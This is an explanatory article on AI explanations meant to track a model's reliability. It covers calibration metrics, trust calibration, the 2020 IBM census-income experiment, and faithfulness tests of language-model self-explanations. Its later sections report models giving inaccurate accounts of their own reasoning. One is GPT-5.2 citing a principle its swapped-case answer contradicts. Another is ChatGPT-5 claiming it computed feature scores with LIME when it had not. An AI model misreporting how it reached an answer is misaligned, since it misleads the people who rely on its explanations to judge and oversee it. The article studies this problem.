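# Explanations designed to track a model's performance or the uncertainty of its predictions

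## Background: explanations, confidence and calibrated trust

An explanation of an AI prediction is information, given with a model or a single prediction, that is meant to show why the model produced its output. Researchers usually judge explanations by whether they describe the model accurately, or by whether people understand and accept them. A smaller line of work tries to build explanations that look different when the model is likely to be wrong, so that readers trust the model more where it is reliable and less where it is not. Such an explanation *tracks* reliability, the true chance that a prediction is correct. The idea takes its account of confidence from machine learning and its account of trust from research into automation.

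### Classifiers and kinds of explanation

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Suppose a bank uses one to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. The classifier receives a few features (income, years in the current job, existing debt) and returns a probability for each class, say 0.90 for "repays" and 0.10 for "defaults". The class with the higher probability is the prediction, and its probability is the model's confidence, as Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) define it in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*. Confidence may not match reliability, which is how often such predictions are right.

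The bank could explain the 0.90 in several ways. A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. An example-based explanation shows similar past applicants and what happened to their loans. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would flip the prediction, such as a larger existing debt. A written explanation gives reasons in ordinary language, such as the applicant's steady income and nine years in the same job. Language models can write such reasons for their own answers or for another model's prediction.

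In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) stress that attribution is a narrow part of explanation and separate it from causal analysis. A large contribution from income does not establish that a pay rise would make a loan applicant more likely to repay. Most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference.

### The additive rule

The best-known attributions use Shapley values, which come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to model predictions under the name SHAP. Their attributions obey an additive rule:

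prediction = base value + sum of the contributions

The base value is the model's average output when none of the features is known. Each contribution is the change in expected output from learning one feature. That change usually depends on which features are already known, so the method averages it over every order in which the features could be learned.

Two features are enough to see how this works. Let the base value be 0.60. With income alone known, the expected output is 0.75; with job tenure alone, 0.65; with both, 0.90. If income arrives first, it adds 0.15 and tenure then adds another 0.15. If tenure arrives first, it adds 0.05 and income adds 0.25. The averages are 0.20 for income and 0.10 for tenure, and 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.90. For *d* features, the contribution of feature *i* is

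φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, among additive attributions, only this formula has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the output, a missing feature receives zero, and a feature whose effect grows does not lose credit. The result does not specify what "missing" means. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two features, both equal to 1. The features share the credit equally when the reference input is (0, 0), but the second feature gets all of it when the reference input is (1, 0), though the model and the prediction are the same. The scale also matters, because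 many tools attribute the raw score that a model computes before converting it to a probability, and the contributions then add up to that score.

The additive rule also contains no term for the true outcome. If the applicant defaults, the contributions still add up to 0.90. Such an attribution can convey information about reliability only through the output it divides up, so it matters a good deal how well that output indicates correctness.

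### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which about 80 should be correct. Formally, the probability that a prediction is correct, given confidence *p*, equals *p* for every value of *p*.

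The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compares accuracy with average confidence in each:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Zero is the best value. Discrimination is a different property: the ability of a score to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which comes from signal detection. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUC as a bet. Someone draws one correct and one incorrect prediction at random and bets that the correct one has the higher confidence. The AUC is how often the bet wins. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 means perfect ranking.

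The table shows ten invented predictions, seven of them correct, with three scores that a model might attach to them.

| Prediction | Correct? | Varied score | Constant score | Compressed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 2 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 3 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 4 | yes | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.99 |
| 5 | yes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 6 | yes | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
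| 7 | no | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 8 | yes | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| 9 | no | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| 10 | no | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.97 |
| **ECE** | | 0.16 | 0 | 0.28 |
| **AUC** | | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.86 |

For the varied score, the four predictions at 0.9 are all correct, a gap of 0.10. At 0.8, two of three are correct, a gap of 0.13, and at 0.6 one of three is, a gap of 0.27. Weighting the gaps by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 gives an ECE of 0.16. (Ten cases are far too few for a real estimate; they only keep the arithmetic short.)

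The AUC compares each of the seven correct predictions with each of the three incorrect ones, which makes 21 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher score in 16 pairs, the two tie in four, and the incorrect prediction has the higher score in one. If ties count as half, the AUC is 18/21, or 0.86.

The constant score is 0.7, and the model is right 70% of the time. Confidence equals accuracy in the only occupied bin, so the ECE is zero. All 21 pairs tie, so the AUC is 0.5. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, use such a flat profile to show that a perfectly calibrated score can be completely uninformative, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting both measures for the same reason. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think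 They Know*, print an AUC formula that counts only strict wins, not ties, which would give the constant score zero.

The compressed score has the opposite fault. It keeps the order of the varied score, so the AUC stays at 0.86, but it squeezes every value into the range from 0.97 to 0.99. All ten predictions fall in the top bin, where average confidence is 0.981 and accuracy is 0.70. A computer could still use this score to sort the cases, but a person would see near-certainty for every prediction.

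ECE counts a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy the same at any level of confidence, which is a weakness in high-stakes use. Martin-Maroto and colleagues object that such gaps are not equivalent failures. At a confidence of 0.55, an overconfident model with this gap makes 50 errors in a hundred predictions instead of the expected 45. At 0.95, it makes ten errors instead of five, twice as many as expected.

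### Two kinds of uncertainty

A probability of one half can come from different situations. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure about the word as about the coin, but they can look the word up in a dictionary (it means head), while no available information would tell them how the coin will land.

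*Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from randomness or noise in the data, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a person's or model's limited knowledge. In the loan example, two applicants with identical features may behave differently. This uncertainty is aleatoric because no model that uses only those features can tell the applicants apart. An applicant whose occupation is rare in the training data raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model has had little to learn from. A probability estimate can also be epistemically uncertain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from too little data.

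A common formal version compares several plausible models and splits their total uncertainty into the average uncertainty within each model, which many researchers call aleatoric, and the disagreement between models, which they call epistemic. Suppose a bank trains ten versions of its classifier. If every version returns a probability of 0.5, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it within the models. If five versions return 0 and five return 1, the average probability is still 0.5 and the total is still one bit, but all of it comes from disagreement.

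Those labels are disputed. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) objects that nothing in the formula refers to learning or additional data, so one cannot conclude from the algebra alone that more data would reduce the disagreement. Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already pointed out that whether uncertainty is "reducible" depends on the setting. Two groups of applicants may overlap completely on income and debt but separate cleanly once the bank adds their repayment history, which removes uncertainty that had looked like noise.

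Definitions of epistemic uncertainty can give opposite answers. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, considers a belief split between two extreme hypotheses, such as that a coin always lands heads or always lands tails. Epistemic uncertainty in this case is at its maximum if it means disagreement, but small if it means the number of hypotheses still possible, since only two remain. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds that researchers use these two terms inconsistently and sometimes draw misleading connections between uncertainty and predictive accuracy.

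The distinction is still a useful rough guide to action. The source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who must decide at once, but it matters to a loan officer who can postpone the decision, because another document may resolve a lack of knowledge and will not reduce noise. Limited knowledge is also more likely to mislead someone reading a confidence score, since a model can return 0.95 for a kind of applicant that was rare in its training data.

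### Trust, reliance and calibrated trust

The vocabulary for how people respond to such systems comes from research on autopilots, process control and other automation. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They write that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes intentions, and intentions lead to reliance if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance, so a change in reliance does not by itself prove that trust has changed.

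Reliance can go wrong in two ways, which Lee and See, following earlier work, call misuse and disuse. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Research on AI predictions uses the term *over-reliance* for following a model's output when it is wrong.

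Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Lee and See add two properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability, and it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. It is roughly analogous to discrimination in a model's score. A user who gives each of the ten predictions in the table a 70% chance of being right has trust that is well calibrated on average but has no resolution. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to its capability at a particular moment.

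Increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it. Lee and See advise designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Suppose a model makes 100 predictions and 70 are right. A user who follows 60% of them without distinguishing good from bad accepts 42 right predictions and 18 wrong ones. If a persuasive explanation raises that rate to 90% across the board, the user accepts 63 right and 27 wrong, so over-reliance rises along with acceptance. Better calibration would lead the user to accept more right predictions and fewer wrong ones. Studies of AI predictions use *trust calibration* for both the trust people state and the trust researchers infer from behaviour, but Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance is a reason to treat the behavioural measure with some care.

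### The two targets

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues proposed two targets for explanations that aim to calibrate trust. The first is the model's overall performance. An explanation of a classifier that is right 95% of the time should leave a different impression from an explanation of one that is right 70% of the time. The second is the uncertainty of a single prediction. Within the same classifier, the explanation of a prediction that is close to a coin flip should look different from the explanation of a safe one. An explanation can meet the first target without meeting the second. A display that always read 0.7 would be accurate about the model in the table, but it would not help a loan officer find the three wrong predictions. This difference matters most to the person the prediction is about. Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that in medical diagnosis, a patient wants to know how reliable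 the test result is in her own case, which the test's average reliability does not tell her.

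## The experiment that led to the proposal

The two targets come from the closing discussion of an experiment. Zhang and colleagues at IBM Research tested whether people rely on a model more appropriately when they see its confidence in each prediction or an explanation of that prediction. Other researchers had recommended explanations for this purpose. The reasoning was that an uncertain prediction might have no strong features behind it, so its explanation would look ambivalent and make the reader cautious. As far as Zhang and colleagues knew, nobody had tested this on people who make decisions with an AI's help.

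Zhang and colleagues also looked for a task at which people and the model would perform at a similar level, to avoid a problem in earlier work. In a 2019 study of deception detection by Lai and Tan, the AI was right 87% of the time and people only 51%. Anything that pushed people towards the AI's answer therefore improved their results, and people became more willing to accept its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

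### The task

The participants, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (an online marketplace for small tasks), guessed whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw eight attributes of each person: age, sex, race, marital status, years of education, type of employer, occupation and weekly working hours. They also saw how many out of ten people with each attribute earned more than $50,000 (5 out of 10 for executives and managers, for example). These numbers gave participants some of the background knowledge that a professional would have, but they still had to combine the eight numbers themselves.

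Each participant did 20 practice trials and then 40 main trials. In each main trial, they first made their own guess, then saw whatever information about the AI their group received, and then chose either their own answer or the AI's as final. After each trial they learned whether they and the AI had been right. A correct final answer earned five cents and a wrong one cost two, on top of a base payment of $3.

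Confidence in a two-class prediction runs from 50% to 100%. The researchers divided this range into five bands of ten points and drew eight trials from each band for every participant, so that low-confidence predictions came up as often as high-confidence ones. This lowered the AI's accuracy from 84% on ordinary test cases to about 75%, which is what a calibrated model should score when its confidence values are spread evenly over the range. People on their own were right about 65% of the time. The researchers checked that the model's probabilities matched the outcomes well, so its confidence was a good guide to its reliability in this experiment.

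### Showing the confidence score

The first experiment had 72 participants, nine in each of eight conditions. The conditions varied three things. Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, worded as the number of times out of ten that the model is correct on similar individuals. Half saw the AI's prediction, while the others had to decide whether to hand the case over without seeing the prediction. Half worked with a model that did not use marital status, and knew that they had this information in addition to what the model used.

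The main measure was the switch percentage. When participants could see the AI's prediction, this was the percentage of disagreements in which they switched to the AI's answer. When they could not see it, this was the percentage of all trials in which they handed the decision to the AI. Zhang and colleagues call this trust, though in Lee and See's terms it is reliance.

People who saw the confidence score switched more often overall (p = .035), and they switched more when the model was more confident. Without the score, people switched at about the same rate in every confidence band. The effect of showing the score therefore depended on the confidence band, and this interaction was significant (F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001). F compares the variation that an effect accounts for with the variation left over, and chance alone would give a value near 1.

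When the AI's confidence was above 80%, people who saw its confidence score relied on the AI much more than those who did not. Between 50% and 80%, showing the score made little difference, although people seemed to switch to the AI's prediction slightly less when they saw a score below 60%. The score mostly increased reliance on high-confidence predictions and did less to reduce reliance on low-confidence ones.

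The same pattern held whether or not participants could see the prediction itself. Leaving marital status out of the model did not change how often participants switched, which was reasonable because that version was only one percentage point less accurate. Their final answers did not become more accurate either, probably because they struggled with the same cases as the model.

### Showing the bar charts

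The second experiment replaced the confidence score with an explanation. Nine new participants did the same task with the full model and saw a bar chart of Shapley values with each of its predictions. Orange bars marked attributes that pushed the prediction towards an income above $50,000, and blue bars marked those that pushed it towards an income below that. A light blue bar at the bottom showed the base value. The researchers compared this group with two groups of nine from the first experiment, one that had seen the confidence score and one that had seen only the prediction.

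The confidence group switched more than the group without extra information (p = .011) and the chart group (p < .001). Those two groups did not differ detectably from each other (p = .66). Final accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups (p = .457), and the chart group's accuracy was, if anything, lower.

The figure of .66 compares only average switching rates. An explanation that calibrated reliance perfectly could still leave the average unchanged, by raising reliance on safe predictions and lowering it on doubtful ones. The main evidence that the charts did not do this is that the chart group's plotted switching rate stayed roughly flat across the five bands. The interaction across all three groups was significant (F(8,96) = 3.81, p < .001), but the confidence group alone could have produced that result.

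### What nine participants can establish

With nine people per group, the usual power calculation gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.4 standard deviations, which is very large for behavioural research. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the charts. The 40 trials per person only partly make up for the small groups, because a participant could switch only after disagreeing with the AI. Someone who disagreed on two of the eight trials in a band could have a switching rate there of only 0%, 50% or 100%. The chart group also took part in a separate experiment, so random assignment does not protect the comparison.

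The result does support the narrower claim that this chart was a weaker signal than the confidence score. Groups of nine were large enough to show the score's effect, and the chart group differed clearly from the group that saw the score.

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) describes a larger study, which used the same census data with 102 students. The students judged ten cases that the model had flagged as high earners, first with only the attributes and the confidence score, and then with a Shapley chart added. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, showed that the charts changed accuracy by less than five percentage points. This is evidence that the charts had no useful effect, which a p-value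 of .66 cannot provide. However, the study measured what a chart adds to a confidence score, and the chart group in the 2020 experiment had no score.

Papantonis and Belle (2025), in *Why not both?*, repeated the income task with 112 people and the same number of attributes, and raised the threshold to $100,000 to account for inflation. Participants who saw predictions with confidence scores reported relying on the model about 19% more when its confidence was high. There was no such difference in a group that also saw how often the model correctly identifies high and low earners, or in a group that saw all this plus Shapley charts. Rated trust did follow confidence in the chart group, but that group also saw the scores, so it is unclear how much the charts contributed. The charts improved understanding. When asked which attribute mattered most for a particular person, 64% of the chart group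 answered correctly and nobody in the other groups did. But the chart group was no better at spotting wrong predictions, on a test of only two questions.

How well explanations work may depend on how much people know about the subject. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, tested four kinds of explanation on 782 people who predicted whether defendants would reoffend and 561 who predicted which trees grow in an area. According to the journal version, *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, many explanations did not help people recognise uncertainty or calibrate their trust on tasks they knew little about. Feature contributions did better where people knew more. The 2020 result is therefore weak evidence about people such as loan officers who read such charts every day.

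### How a close call can look like a safe one

By the additive rule, a reader could recover the model's confidence from the charts in the 2020 experiment by adding up all the bars. This is easiest to see in log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers compute their raw score. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below it. A total near zero therefore means a probability near 0.5. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)) converts the total back to a probability.

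The table shows invented contributions for two people. The model predicts a high income for both.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| Marital status | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Occupation | −0.5 | +0.8 |
| Years of education | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Age | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Hours per week | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Sex, race, type of employer | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Total log-odds** | **0.1** | **2.3** |
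| **Probability of high income** | **0.52** | **0.91** |

For Person A, the orange bars add up to 2.2 and the blue bars, including the base value, add up to 2.1, so the prediction is very close. For Person B, the orange bars add up to 3.5 and the only blue bar is the base value of 1.2. But the longest bar has the same label, length and colour in both charts. The reason it shows is sensible, since married people in these data more often earn over $50,000. A reader who checks whether the top bar makes sense will therefore conclude that it does in both charts.

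To see the difference, the reader has to add up the bars of each color by eye, subtract the blue total from the orange, remember to add the base value, and judge how far the result is from zero. Even then, equal distances do not mean equal changes in probability. An extra 0.5 raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.62, but 0.91 only to 0.94.

Zhang and colleagues offer the same account, as a guess. They show two charts from low-confidence trials in which marital status was the main reason for predicting a higher income, and note that this reason would appear often at any confidence level. They suspect that people without training in machine learning did not think to add up the bars and instead checked whether the top features were plausible. They did not ask participants how they had read the charts. Weerts and colleagues collected written reflections from students, which fit the guess fairly well.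 The students treated an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was correct, and adjusted the confidence score up or down when an explanation seemed odd. They wrote the reflections afterwards and in groups, so the reflections may not describe what they did at the time.

### Other possible causes

Zhang and colleagues list several other possible reasons. One is that the charts may have given people too much to take in, or that some participants may have ignored them. If so, the obvious remedy is to show fewer bars, but this conflicts with the account above, because a chart without its smaller bars no longer adds up to the prediction.

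Another possible cause is the visual design. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence for this. Its studies, with 818 non-experts, compared several ways of drawing explanations for loan-decision models, some of them biased. Charts that explicitly stated each feature's contribution improved understanding and made bias easier to notice, which lowered trust. Changing only the drawing so that people perceived less bias raised trust slightly, even though the model was just as biased. The 2020 experiment tested only one drawing, so it cannot separate the effect of Shapley values from the effect of the orange and blue bars that displayed them.

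The paper also mentions that the algorithm itself may not reflect certainty faithfully. This seems less likely to be the main problem, because the total does not depend on how the method divides the credit, and it was a good guide to reliability in this experiment.

Finally, the model may have had no flaw that people could spot from an explanation. In an earlier study by other researchers, explanations revealed that an image classifier relied on snow in the background when classifying huskies, which is obviously a bad reason. Marriage and occupation are sensible factors for a census model to weigh, but a model that weighs them will still be wrong about many individuals.

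### The proposal

Although the confidence score had worked where the chart had not, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons to want more than a score. Many models' scores are poorly calibrated, some people may not know how to interpret a number, and a score does not describe the kinds of case on which the model tends to fail, so a person would have to learn those from long experience.

They therefore invite other researchers to design explanations specifically for trust calibration, some "sensitive to the model performance" and others "sensitive to the prediction uncertainty". These goals would be added to older ones such as faithfulness and acceptance. The paper calls this a starting point and gives no method for reaching either goal. It mentions two existing kinds of explanation that might do better than bar charts. One shows only the few features whose change would flip the prediction,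 and the other compares the case with examples from other classes. The paper concedes, however, that little is known about what makes an explanation respond to reliability or what makes a reader distrust it.

The paper also doesn't define "sensitive". The charts that failed were already sensitive in the literal sense, since their totals changed with the model's confidence. To be useful, the requirement has to be that readers notice the change, and Zhang and colleagues do insist that the final test involve the intended users. The experiment also addresses only one of the two targets, the uncertainty of predictions. It compared predictions from the same model, or from two models of nearly equal accuracy, so it provides no evidence on whether an explanation could reveal that one model is much worse than another.

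Two of the three authors returned to the subject in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), for which 35 specialists in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers rated twelve criteria for a good explanation. For decision support, they gave the highest combined rating to reflecting how certain the AI is (4.31 out of 5), narrowly ahead of faithfulness (4.22). The team knew of no established way to measure whether an explanation reflects the AI's certainty. They suggested either testing whether people can tell from an explanation that a prediction is uncertain, or calculating how closely the prominence of uncertainty in the explanation matches the true uncertainty.

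## How tracking differs from faithfulness and from acceptance

To test tracking, researchers compare an explanation with the correctness of the model's predictions. The older goals of faithfulness and acceptance require different comparisons. To test faithfulness, researchers compare the explanation with the model's own computation or behaviour. To test acceptance, they look at users' ratings of the explanation, or at how often users go along with the prediction. An explanation can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other two.

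### A test for each goal

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They advise against using human judgement to test faithfulness, because someone who knew how the model reasoned would not need the explanation. They also advise against testing it with correct answers, because these reflect what people think the model should have done, and an explanation has to meet the same standard whether the prediction is right or wrong.

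Researchers usually probe a model's behaviour by changing its input. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert a word or phrase into a question, then check whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. In their example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the word "secretly" is added, the model answers that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the new answer would mention the secrecy, but would leave it out if the insertion had changed nothing.

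Over many questions, they measure the correlation between change and mention. Suppose that 20 of 100 insertions change the answer. The explanations mention 15 of those 20, and also mention ten of the 80 that changed nothing. The correlation is

φ = (15 × 70 − 5 × 10) / √(20 × 80 × 25 × 75) ≈ 0.58

A model that never mentioned an insertion would match in the 80 cases out of 100 where the insertion didn't change its answer, but its correlation would count as zero. Cheah and colleagues trained two small language models by rewarding them for mentioning insertions that changed their answers and not mentioning those that didn't, and the correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. The test doesn't measure whether the answers are correct.

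Acceptance is easier to measure. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) recruited people who knew football well and showed them a model's estimate of the chance that a shot would score, along with a Shapley explanation. The participants rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. Other researchers count how often people adopt the prediction. Neither measure depends on whether the prediction was right.

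A test of tracking requires the correct answers. The researcher shows readers a mix of right and wrong predictions, each with its explanation, and compares how often readers follow each kind. A second group sees only the predictions, since readers may spot some errors without explanations.

That procedure suits the uncertainty of single predictions. For the performance of a whole model, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) describe a test in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They call trust *warranted* if the model's actual ability to do its job causes it. If a polished interface causes the trust, making the model worse will not reduce it, so the trust is unwarranted even if the model happens to be good. The test is to measure trust before and after changing the model's real quality, for instance by handicapping it. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust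 is warranted. A change in the right direction can still be much too small, as it would be if users trusted a nearly perfect model 95% of the time and still trusted it 90% of the time after its accuracy fell by half.

### Three invented explanations

Suppose a bank tests three ways of explaining its loan model on 200 predictions that applicants in seasonal work will repay. Only half of these predictions are right, but the model is overconfident about these applicants and gives every prediction a confidence of about 0.95.

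The *income account* cites the applicant's income, which drives the predictions. The *postcode warning* warns the reader whenever a separate error detector predicts a mistake, and attributes the mistake to the applicant's postcode, which the model ignores. The *education story* is a well-written paragraph about the applicant's schooling, which the model also ignores.

| | Income account | Postcode warning | Education story |
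|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes when the named feature changes | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Readers follow right predictions | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Readers follow wrong predictions | 80% | 30% | 95% |
| **Overall agreement** | 80% | 55% | 95% |
| **AUC of readers' choices** | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The income explanation is faithful, but it doesn't help readers find the errors. The model did rely on income and its confidence was high, so an accurate description of its reasoning seems equally sound in all 200 cases.

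The postcode warning, by contrast, helps readers avoid most of the bad loans but misleads anyone who uses it to learn about the model. A regulator checking whether the model discriminates by neighbourhood would wrongly conclude that it does.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a purer version of the postcode warning. Their fictional system explains a text classifier by highlighting words. When the classifier is right, the system highlights random content words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. Readers find the punctuation unconvincing and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance is no evidence of faithfulness. (No real system could work quite like this, because it would have to know which predictions are wrong. It would have to use an estimate of reliability instead.)

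The education story wins the most agreement and fails both of the other tests.

### Agreement and discrimination

The last row of the table treats each reader's decision to follow or not as a score with two values. The reader ranks a right and a wrong prediction correctly by following only the right one, and following both or neither counts as a tie. With ties worth half, the AUC simplifies to

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of right predictions followed − share of wrong predictions followed)

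For the postcode warning, the AUC is ½ + ½ × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.75. An explanation that raises both shares by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them, so it adds no discrimination. This also holds for readers who already have some discernment. If they follow 80% of right predictions and 50% of wrong ones, the AUC is 0.65. A persuasive explanation that raises these shares to 90% and 60% leaves the AUC at 0.65.

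This measure can be misleading when people follow nearly all or nearly none of the predictions. Someone who follows every prediction has a difference of zero, even if they could have picked out the errors when asked. An explanation that pushes people close to full agreement can therefore lower the AUC of their choices without changing their ability to notice errors. Studies that also ask people how sure they are can separate this ability from the tendency to agree.

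### Confidence that foretells behaviour but not correctness

Experiments on language models show a similar separation. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, help an observer predict the models' behaviour. Each model answered a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case from the same dataset, usually one that differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. If an explanation gives age as the deciding factor, for example, an observer should expect a different answer for a much older patient.

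The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

It ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models. The models also stated their confidence as high, medium or low, and Mayne and colleagues pooled the results by level:

| Stated confidence | Observers' accuracy without explanation | With explanation | Model's own answers correct |
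|---|---|---|---|
| High | 67.4% | 79.4% | 57.3% |
| Medium | 68.6% | 78.8% | 58.1% |
| Low | 59.4% | 63.9% | 67.8% |

When a model stated high confidence, its explanation improved the observers' accuracy by about 12 points, compared with under five at low confidence. High confidence was therefore a sign, on average, that the explanation described the model well, even though the confident answers were no more likely to be correct.

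The 67.8% figure does not show that low confidence is a good sign. The models used the low-confidence label in only about 2% of cases, and some used it more often than others. The accuracy figures by confidence level also pool all the models, which could hide a link between confidence and correctness within a single model. The link between confidence and usefulness is better supported. In all eight proprietary models, the gain was larger at high confidence than at medium, though results for the smaller open models were mixed.

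The gain is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The replacements achieved normalised gains of 28% to 33%, two to four points below those of the models' own explanations. The difference is evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that other models lack, but most of the benefit came from reasons any capable model could have supplied.

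One of the seven datasets consists of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. These have no agreed right answer, so an explanation cannot track whether the model is correct, but it can still be unfaithful. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let the car continue straight, killing four men and sparing four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. A reader could find the principle reasonable and still be misled about what the model would do.

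### Faithfulness on right and wrong predictions

Faithfulness could still be an indirect clue to correctness if explanations became less faithful when the model was wrong. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested this by having models decide whether two records, such as two shop listings for a camera, describe the same thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B each gave an answer and scored each feature's importance. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring features in steps, from the top 10% to the top 90%, and plotted how prediction quality fell. If the scores are faithful, performance drops early and the area under the curve is small.

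Lower numbers therefore mean greater faithfulness, and a negative difference between right and wrong predictions means the explanations were more faithful when the model was right. For Claude, the difference was −0.47 with a plain prompt and −0.48 with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. It shrank to −0.09 when the prompt included ten worked examples. For the other two models, it was between −0.05 and 0. It was also about zero for established attribution methods, which change the input and query the model again instead of prompting it for scores.

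Teofili and colleagues suggest that the models may be rationalising after the fact, and that hard cases may cause both errors and less coherent scores. They measure performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches that the model finds. However, they do not make clear whether they compare predictions with the true labels or with the model's original answers. If they use the true labels, wrong predictions start with an F1 of zero, and removing the features responsible for the error would raise the score. The large area for Claude's wrong predictions could then mean that its explanations had found the right features. The near-zero differences for the established methods fit better with a comparison to the original answers, because those methods found influential features in general and should also have shown a large gap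 if the true labels had been used, but the result for Claude is still only suggestive.

Even on the simpler reading, the difference is not tracking, because a reader who sees a list of scores would have to remove features and rerun the model to discover that the list was unfaithful. The explanations may also look better than they are. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 how it had computed its scores, it most often described LIME, a standard method that fits a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs, and gave the formulas. None of the three models had run such an algorithm, and some of ChatGPT-5's replies stated that the values were placeholders.

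### Poor explanations and uncertain predictions

Stradiotti and colleagues asked whether a model's uncertain predictions are also the ones with poor explanations. They built a filter that withholds a prediction when its explanation is poor, and compared it with the usual approach of withholding the least confident predictions. On benchmark data, they counted an explanation as poor if it was among the 10% least faithful or the 10% least stable (the method could easily have produced a different explanation), or if it conflicted with simulated expert views about which features should matter.

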